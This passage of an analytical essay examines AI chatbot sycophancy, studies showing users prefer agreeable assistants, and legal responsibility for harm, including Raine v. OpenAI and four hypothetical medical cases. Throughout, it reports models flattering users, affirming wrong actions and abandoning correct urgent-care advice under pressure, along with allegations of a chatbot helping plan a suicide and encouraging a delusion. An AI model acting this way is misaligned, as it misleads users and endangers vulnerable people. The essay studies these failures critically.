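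OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish a comparison of the model with and without the new reward. Outside evidence makes the explanation more believable. Parikh's tests of OLMo also linked one stage of training to stronger deference to users. Fortune (2026) quotes an earlier paper from Anthropic, the company behind Claude, which found that sycophancy is "likely driven in part by human preference judgments".

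More recent evidence suggests that ratings can still reward the wrong things. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on chatbots, describes a finding that users gave higher ratings to conversations that could lead them to false beliefs, or to actions against their own values, than to conversations with an ordinary helpful assistant.

In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. It also promised more personalisation to give users greater control. That may help people who want a less flattering assistant, but personalisation could also increase sycophancy, as it did in most of the models Jain and colleagues tested. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

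### Do people prefer agreeable assistants?

People seem to prefer agreeable assistants, at least right after using them. The best-known evidence is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026), which first compared how 11 models and people answered questions about personal problems. In one example described by The Decoder, somebody asked whether it was acceptable to hang their trash on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply explained that visitors should take their trash home, while GPT-4o called the user's intention to clean up "commendable".

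According to the article's abstract, models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reported this as "49 percent more likely". The figure is almost certainly 49 percentage points. On general advice questions, humans affirmed the user 39% of the time and models averaged about 87%, which is 48 percentage points higher. A relative increase of 48% would put the models at only 58%.

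Models affirmed 51% of Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. The human rate was zero because the researchers had selected posts with that verdict, so a relative increase could not be calculated. Models affirmed 47% of statements about harmful or dishonest acts. The headline number is probably the average of the three rates, 48%, 51% and 47%, which rounds to 49%.

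The 87% also leaves out replies that didn't clearly take a position. The median model clearly took a position on only 885 of the 3,027 general questions.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict and read a single reply. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The reply or chatbot either affirmed the participant's actions or disapproved of them. The table shows the difference affirmation made, on scales from 1 to 7.

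| Participants' rating | Imagined conflict, varied tone | Imagined conflict, varied source | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Would use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

A friendly tone didn't change the effect on people's judgments, and neither did telling them that an AI rather than a person had written the reply. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after an affirming one.

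The experiments had no neutral condition because people often took neutral replies as approval. They therefore show that people prefer approval to disapproval, which is a weaker finding than a preference for sycophancy over balanced advice. In the live chats, nobody outside the conflict knew who had been right, so some people who became surer of themselves may have been correct. But in the imagined conflicts, a large community had judged the person to be in the wrong.

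Lee (2026), in the Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose the AI that agrees"), describes another experiment, by Braden Hall and William Hart, published in *Computers in Human Behavior*. The 438 participants each picked a relationship problem they cared about and discussed it with one of three chatbots: one that validated their thinking, one that challenged it, or a popular model with its default behavior.

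People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more willing to use it again, but those who talked to the challenging one wrote longer messages and explained their thinking in more depth. They also felt they had learned more, though this doesn't mean they had. The default chatbot had about the same effects as the validating one.

Some harms may appear only later. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) bases the finding in its title on five studies with 3,075 people, one of which lasted three weeks. If an agreeable assistant makes friends seem tiring by comparison, people may want the assistant more, and their later ratings will partly reflect its effect on them.

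### Did users choose the sycophancy?

Lee argues that agreeable AI is the accumulated result of choices by people who want agreement, and reports that Hall and Hart also lean towards this view. Their experiment shows that people like validation and that a default chatbot resembles a validating one. It doesn't show that the preference caused the resemblance, but the evidence from training makes that plausible. So users' preferences probably help cause sycophancy, though this doesn't settle whether users chose it.

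A thumbs-up shows only that a user liked one reply, but training turns it into a general tendency. A user who gives one to a kind comment on a poem hasn't agreed that the assistant should also be kind about a plan to stop taking medicine. The user can't see the reward or its weight, and has no way to limit the approval to cases where little is at stake.

Many people also don't recognise flattery when they rate it, which makes it hard to say they consented to it. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often described the affirming chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In separate experiments reported by PsyPost, people tended to see sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased.

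Then there are the people who voted the other way, or never voted. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer an agreeable reply and 40% a firm one, and that the model was equally likely to write either before training. In a standard mathematical description of this kind of training, the odds of the agreeable reply afterwards are

(0.6 / 0.4)^(1/*β*)

where *β* is a number the company sets, which is larger the more strongly training holds the model to its earlier behavior. If *β* is 1, the model writes the agreeable reply 60% of the time. If it is 0.1, the odds are about 58 to 1, and 98% of replies are agreeable. The 40% who wanted a firm answer almost never get one. Real training is messier than this, but a modest majority can still become a nearly uniform product.

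For an individual user, other people's ratings are therefore part of the system. Winters could have affected his conversation through what he wrote and, in part, through what ChatGPT had stored about him, but one more thumbs-down from him would have made practically no difference to how OpenAI had trained the model. A study of all users combined may reasonably attribute part of sycophancy to users, but attributing the same share to one harmed person would blame them for strangers' preferences.

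A company can reply that it is meeting real demand. People say they want to come back to agreeable assistants, and a firm that makes its assistant stern may lose them to a competitor. Not all affirmation is bad, either. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy says one of its research groups doubts that the case against sycophancy is complete and is testing how people respond to different amounts of it. Joshi expects little commercial reward for assistants that disagree and sees limits to what governments can do, and therefore concludes that users will have to demand more varied views themselves.

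The demand is real, but companies don't have to measure it with thumbs-up ratings. The GPT-4o update did well in its trial and then drew a backlash within days, so the trial didn't measure something many users cared about. Companies can also aim for less sycophancy and still compete. In December 2025, Anthropic described its latest models as "the least sycophantic of any to date", according to the Associated Press (2026), although that is the company's own assessment.

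Explicit settings would be better evidence of what a user wants, because the user at least makes the choice themselves and knows they are making it. According to CJR, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that ChatGPT should start from a middle position and let users push it a long way, so that if somebody wants it to be conservative, "it should reflect you".

A user who asks for a supportive assistant may want warmth without one-sided facts. In one experiment that PsyPost describes, people enjoyed sycophantic chatbots mainly because the chatbots validated them, while their attitudes became more extreme and certain mainly because the chatbots presented facts one-sidedly. A company could therefore offer much of what people enjoy without leaving out the facts they need.

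## From causal share to responsibility for harm

Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers behind the Google study, said the findings don't "let platforms like Google off the hook", but also that consumers are "in the driver's seat", according to Rutgers University. Both remarks can be true because the first is about responsibility and the second is about causes. A carmaker is still responsible for faulty brakes even though drivers are usually responsible for how they drive.

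A small causal share can also matter a great deal. Quartz quotes the research team's warning that "even a limited number of such exposures can have substantial negative impacts". Google rarely showed participants unreliable news, but one false page about a medicine could injure somebody.

Courts often assign liability without measuring causal shares. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* explains that British and American courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act, and then whether the connection is close enough to hold the defendant responsible. The "but for" test has a yes-or-no answer, so several people can meet it for the same injury, and each can be liable for all of it. An unusual weakness in the victim doesn't excuse the defendant. Under the "thin skull" rule, someone who wrongfully hits a man with a fragile skull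 is liable for the fracture, even if the blow would only have bruised anyone else.

Courts sometimes divide the damages, considering both how strong each causal connection is and how much each side was at fault. But causal shares can depend on the order in which they are calculated, so a jury can't determine a user's percentage of responsibility from experiments alone.

### When a later choice breaks the chain

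The traditional argument for holding users responsible is that they made the last choice. The legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the best-known version in their 1959 book *Causation in the Law*. As quoted in *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), they wrote that the "free, deliberate, and informed intervention of a second person" normally relieves the first person of criminal responsibility. This applies only if the second person intends to exploit the situation the first created and the two are not acting together.

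The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, relied on this principle in *Kennedy (No 2)*. Kennedy gave a man a syringe of heroin, and the man injected himself and died. The court held that Kennedy hadn't caused the man to inject himself, because the law treats informed adults of sound mind as "autonomous beings able to make their own decisions how they will act".

If the same reasoning applied to assistants, OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT only recommended the recliner and that Winters chose to stay in it. Whether that argument succeeds depends on what kind of choice he made.

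Winters knew that he was staying at home, but if his allegations are true, his choice was uninformed because he had a false belief about why he was dizzy. A user who acts on a false answer doesn't know what makes the act dangerous. A general warning that the assistant can make mistakes doesn't help much, because users can't tell from it which answer is wrong, or that the assistant is more likely to be wrong when they have hinted at the answer they want.

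An English murder case, *Field*, raises a similar problem. The defendant encouraged a man to drink large amounts of whisky, hoping it would kill him. The man knew what he was drinking but not why the defendant was pouring it. The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction and compared the victim to a weak swimmer who goes out to sea because a false friend has promised to rescue him.

*Novus Actus and Beyond* objects that expecting to be rescued is not normally why people drink in company. That seems right, but the swimmer is a good comparison for somebody who asks an assistant about a symptom. The user relies on the assistant to judge the danger, so a hidden tendency to agree makes asking it riskier than it looks. Field wanted to hurt someone, but nobody alleges that OpenAI did, so the comparison applies only to what the user knew.

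Most users are free in the ordinary sense, because nobody forces them to follow an answer. Children, people with delusions and people who are very frightened are less free. One of the encyclopedia's conditions for breaking the causal chain is that the agent is responsible, which excludes anyone who is very young, insane or very drunk. *Novus Actus and Beyond* points out that even *Kennedy* is an awkward example of freedom, because the man who injected himself was addicted to the drug.

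Independence is the hardest condition for a company to establish. Under the encyclopedia's list, the defendant must not have supplied the motive of the person who acts later. This is easy to show when somebody types in the address of a favourite news site. Winters had distrusted doctors for years, so part of his motive was his own, but ChatGPT allegedly gave him a medical reason to rest and then praised him for it. As a conversation goes on, it becomes harder to assume that the user's reasons came from outside it.

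That list also requires the later person to be seriously at fault for the harm, usually by intending it or recklessly risking it. A patient who follows bad advice hoping to get better does neither. *Kennedy* is stricter with the victim, since the man who injected himself presumably didn't intend to die. But he knew he was taking heroin, whereas a patient who trusts a false answer may not know there is any risk.

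Judges don't apply the rule consistently. In *Blaue*, a woman who had been stabbed refused a blood transfusion for religious reasons and died. Her refusal was about as free, deliberate and informed as a choice can be, yet the court held her attacker responsible for her death. *Novus Actus and Beyond* concludes that the rule can't explain cases like this and that courts have to consider several factors, including whether the outcome was foreseeable.

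### What else counts

A company can't reasonably prevent a harm that nobody could have predicted. In a case about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it couldn't have known what the gunman was planning, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. By contrast, the families of people killed or injured in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, allege that OpenAI had flagged the attacker's account for "gun violence activity and planning" and failed to tell the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026). These cases involve harm to other people, but the question of what the company knew also arises when users harm themselves.

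A company can also foresee a kind of harm without knowing whom it will affect. OpenAI published its account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update about a month before ChatGPT praised Winters for staying at home. That makes it hard to argue that nobody could have imagined a chatbot praising a bad decision. OpenAI had withdrawn the update before ChatGPT replied to Winters, so the timing doesn't show that the update caused the reply.

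Foreseeability doesn't always settle a case. In *Wallace*, a woman threw acid over a former partner, who later had doctors in Belgium end his life because of his injuries. The Court of Appeal told the trial judge to ask the jury whether his suicide had been reasonably foreseeable. *Novus Actus and Beyond* suggests that the judges expected the jury to find that the attack had caused the death, but the jury didn't.

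Some economists of law would ask who could have prevented the harm with the least expense and effort, because making that party pay gives it a reason to act. In the invented four-cell example, changing the assistant and changing the prompt prevent almost the same amount of harm, but changing the assistant takes far less effort. The company can retrain one model, while millions of users, including people who don't know that their wording matters, would each have to learn to ask neutral questions.

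This argument supports holding the company responsible for sycophancy, though not for everything. A firmer assistant may wrongly correct people or send too many of them to hospital, and those harms count too. Sometimes only the user can easily prevent the harm, for example by mentioning a symptom the assistant couldn't otherwise learn about.

Vulnerability makes a user's choice less free, and it gives a company that knows about it a reason to take more care. But the company often can't tell who is vulnerable, and an assistant that treated every adult as fragile would be patronising. People are entitled to refuse treatment, to take risks and to ask about both without being lectured.

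Respect for adults' choices is therefore a good reason for an assistant to leave the decision to the user, but not a reason to give them false information. If Winters had been told that his symptoms needed urgent care and had stayed at home anyway, OpenAI could have appealed to his autonomy much more convincingly.

### Recommended videos and videos people search for

In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit used a distinction close to the one between exposure and the query. Nylah Anderson's mother sued TikTok after Nylah, who was ten, died attempting the "Blackout Challenge", a dangerous stunt. TikTok's algorithm had put a video of the challenge on Nylah's For You Page, a feed of videos that users don't have to search for.

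A lower court dismissed the case under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that protects online services from liability for what other people post. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, allowed the claims about recommendations to continue. It reasoned that TikTok's choice of videos for the feed was TikTok's own speech, which Section 230 doesn't protect.

The judges explained in a footnote that they reached this conclusion specifically because the recommendation "was not contingent upon any specific user input". They wrote that if Nylah had found the video by searching, TikTok might be "more like a repository of third-party content". They didn't decide whether Section 230 protects search results, so the footnote doesn't establish that users are responsible for what they find by searching.

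The feed depended on Nylah's earlier activity, her age and other information. The court evidently didn't count this as specific input. That seems reasonable, because watching videos isn't the same as asking for a dangerous one. The same reasoning would apply to an assistant's memory, since a person who once mentioned their faith hasn't asked for religious reassurance about a later illness.

Judge Paul Matey, who agreed with only part of the decision, put more weight on what TikTok knew. According to the complaint, the company knew that several children had died after seeing such videos in their feeds. Matey would have protected TikTok from liability for hosting the videos, but not for knowingly distributing and recommending them.

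The decision is controversial. Goldman (2024), in *Bonkers Opinion Repeals Section 230 In the Third Circuit*, points out that the challenge is older than TikTok and argues that holding the wrong party liable doesn't serve justice. But Anderson's claim was that TikTok had recommended the challenge to a child, not that it had invented it. McBrien (2024), in *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning*, agrees with the outcome but not with the court's reasoning. The Third Circuit acknowledged that other appeals courts had ruled differently. One had held that arranging other people's content with an algorithm wasn't enough to make Facebook its creator.

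An assistant's answer doesn't fit either category in the footnote. It resembles a search result because it depends on a specific input, the prompt. But the assistant composes the text, so it isn't a repository of other people's content. A court that looked only at whether the user had asked for something would treat nearly every chatbot answer like a search result, including one that nobody had written before.

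### Does Section 230 cover text the system writes?

Section 230, judging by its wording, probably does not protect OpenAI against claims over what ChatGPT writes. It protects a service only against claims over "information provided by another information content provider", and it defines such a provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. When ChatGPT writes a paragraph about dysautonomia, no other person has provided that paragraph, and OpenAI built and runs the system that produced it.

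A company has a weak defence if it argues that the model learned from other people's writing and that the user's prompt influenced the answer. The definition includes responsibility "in part" and sets no minimum share, so the company can still be partly responsible for creating an answer that a user contributed to. The defence is stronger when an assistant reproduces a passage from a web page word for word, because somebody else wrote that passage. It is weaker when a summary leaves out the page's warning, because the system made that omission.

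Recent rulings on AI text support the same conclusion, though they don't all concern this statute. A court in Munich temporarily barred Google from spreading false claims about two publishers through AI Overviews. An overview had connected the publishers with scams, though none of the linked sources did. As reported in Techdirt's *liability*, the court treated the overview as Google's own content, unlike a list of search results. The court applied German law, so its decision doesn't bind American courts, but the reasoning about authorship would make sense in either country.

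In July 2026, a US court refused to dismiss a lawsuit in which the activist Robby Starbuck accuses Google of defaming him through false AI-generated statements, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Google must now defend the case but has not been found liable.

Section 230 may also be less useful now, even to companies it protects. On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Techdirt's *section 230* criticises the ruling because the law's main benefit had been to end weak cases before they became expensive.

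Social media companies can still argue that the harm came from other people's posts. Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports that Meta tried to overturn a verdict by arguing that the plaintiff was addicted to third-party content rather than to the platforms. A chatbot maker would find that argument much harder to use.

If a company lost Section 230 protection, someone suing it over a false statement would still have to prove the rest of their case, and the company might also have a free speech defence. In a 2025 case against Character Technologies, the maker of the Character.AI chatbots, a judge allowed product liability claims over defects in the app, but not over "ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. Sycophancy is hard to place in this division because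 the tendency to agree comes from how a company trained its model, but users encounter it only in what the model says.

### Misuse as a defence in Raine v. OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager from Orange County, California, sued OpenAI in August 2025 after he died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT discussed methods with him and helped him plan his death. In their complaint, they call this "the predictable result of deliberate design choices", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring system had flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide in his messages.

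In a reply quoted by Futurism, OpenAI said the harm was caused at least partly by Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". According to *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*, the company also argues that he broke its terms of use by getting around its safeguards, and that its FAQ page warns users to check what ChatGPT tells them. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, answered that OpenAI was blaming Adam for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act".

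OpenAI's defence is that Adam made his own choice and that nobody could have foreseen it. The second claim is weak if the complaint describes the flags accurately. The terms of use do little to support that claim, because a company that forbids users to bypass its safeguards evidently expects some of them to try. A teenager's breach of those terms is also not good evidence that he made a free and informed choice.

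The flags would show that OpenAI's software had detected a danger, but the family also needs evidence that a different response would have saved Adam's life.

Since January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 has barred companies from arguing in their defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability and argue that other people were at fault, which leaves room for arguments about misuse.

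The case was still pending in early December 2026. In January, a San Francisco judge had combined it with other suits against OpenAI, for a total of 13, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). By December 1, Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 suits before him. A central dispute, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service, which would protect the company from product liability law. The dispute matters because strict product liability depends on whether a product was defective, whereas for negligence the families have to show that OpenAI was careless.

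State governments are also applying pressure. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on October 14, 2026.

### Four cases

The following verdicts are moral judgments, not predictions about what a court would do. In each case, an adult with dizziness and shortness of breath asks an assistant for advice, stays at home and is seriously injured. As before, we assume that people with both symptoms need urgent care.

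#### A neutral question and a false answer

Suppose a user asks an assistant what could cause their symptoms, and the assistant wrongly replies that they are harmless. If the user stays at home and is harmed as a result, the company bears most of the responsibility. The user chose to ask and chose to stay at home, but made the second choice because of a false answer to a reasonable question. The main exception is a user who had good reason to know better, such as a doctor.

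This verdict requires a record of the answer as it appeared on the screen, medical evidence that it was wrong, and evidence that the user relied on it and that going to hospital would have prevented the injury. Calling the company careless also requires knowing how often the assistant makes such errors and whether reasonable testing would have found them. If the mistake is very rare and the system was otherwise well tested, the injury may call for compensation without the company deserving much blame.

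#### A leading question and an agreeable answer

Suppose instead that the user writes "It's just stress, right?" and the assistant agrees. The user's wording contributed to the false answer, but a user who hopes for good news hasn't consented to be misled. The company should still bear most of the responsibility if the assistant would have recommended urgent care in reply to a neutral question.

A larger causal share for the user can mean more responsibility for the company. In the four-cell example, comparing the two questions attributes 17 of the 18 points to the leading prompt in one order of calculation. Those 17 points are also the best evidence against the company, because they show that its assistant usually gets the answer right but abandons it when the user hints at another one.

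To establish this, investigators would have to ask both questions many times, using the same version of the model with the same instructions and memories. It would also help to know whether the company had tested for sycophancy before release. If the assistant gives the wrong answer to both questions, the wording made no difference and the case is like the previous one. The user is more responsible if they deliberately left out the shortness of breath, because even a good assistant might then have agreed that stress was likely.

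#### Insistence after a correction

Suppose the assistant clearly advises urgent care, and the user replies, "You're wrong. Just tell me it's stress." If the assistant keeps to its advice and the user stays home, the user is mainly responsible. They had the relevant information and rejected it, so this is the closest of the four cases to the choice Hart and Honoré described.

If the assistant gives in, the user and the company are both responsible. The user had seen the correct advice but may believe the assistant has reconsidered it. The company built a system that withdrew a safety warning without any new medical reason. I would hold the company more responsible if the reversal sounded like a fresh assessment, and the user more responsible if they said they knew the advice was right and wanted comfort anyway.

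Judging responsibility here requires the order and exact wording of the messages. A specific instruction to seek urgent care matters much more than a standard line about consulting a professional. It also matters whether the user added a relevant fact, such as a recent examination, and whether they were able to make the decision. The judgment for a well-informed adult doesn't apply to a teenager in crisis, even one who pushed past the safeguards, which is roughly OpenAI's account of Adam Raine.

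#### A long conversation in which each side encourages the other

In the last case, the user has talked to the assistant for weeks. They have come to believe that the symptoms are a sign of spiritual awakening, and the assistant has encouraged this belief. The user may have introduced the idea, but their reasons now come partly from the assistant, and a delusion makes their choice less free.

The company's responsibility usually grows as such a conversation continues. There may be little to notice after two messages, but by several hundred the company has had many chances to detect the problem and respond differently. The law doesn't usually hold people liable for failing to prevent harm, but the encyclopedia lists exceptions for people who undertook to help or who created the danger. A company whose assistant has spent weeks giving health advice and encouraging a delusion could plausibly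 fall under both exceptions.

One can therefore hold the company responsible for failing to interrupt the delusion without proving that its assistant started it. Courts may have to consider similar claims. In a suit over a murder-suicide, the plaintiff alleges that OpenAI designed its chatbot in a way that deluded a mentally unwell man into violence. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that a federal judge let the suit proceed alongside a state court case without deciding who was responsible.

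This verdict needs the most evidence: the complete logs, the stored memories, any warnings the company's software produced, what the company did about them, and an account of the user's health and beliefs before the conversations began. A replay test can show that another model would have challenged the delusion, but it can't show whether this user would have listened. Without evidence on that point, one can conclude that the company failed to take proper care, but not that better care would have prevented the injury.
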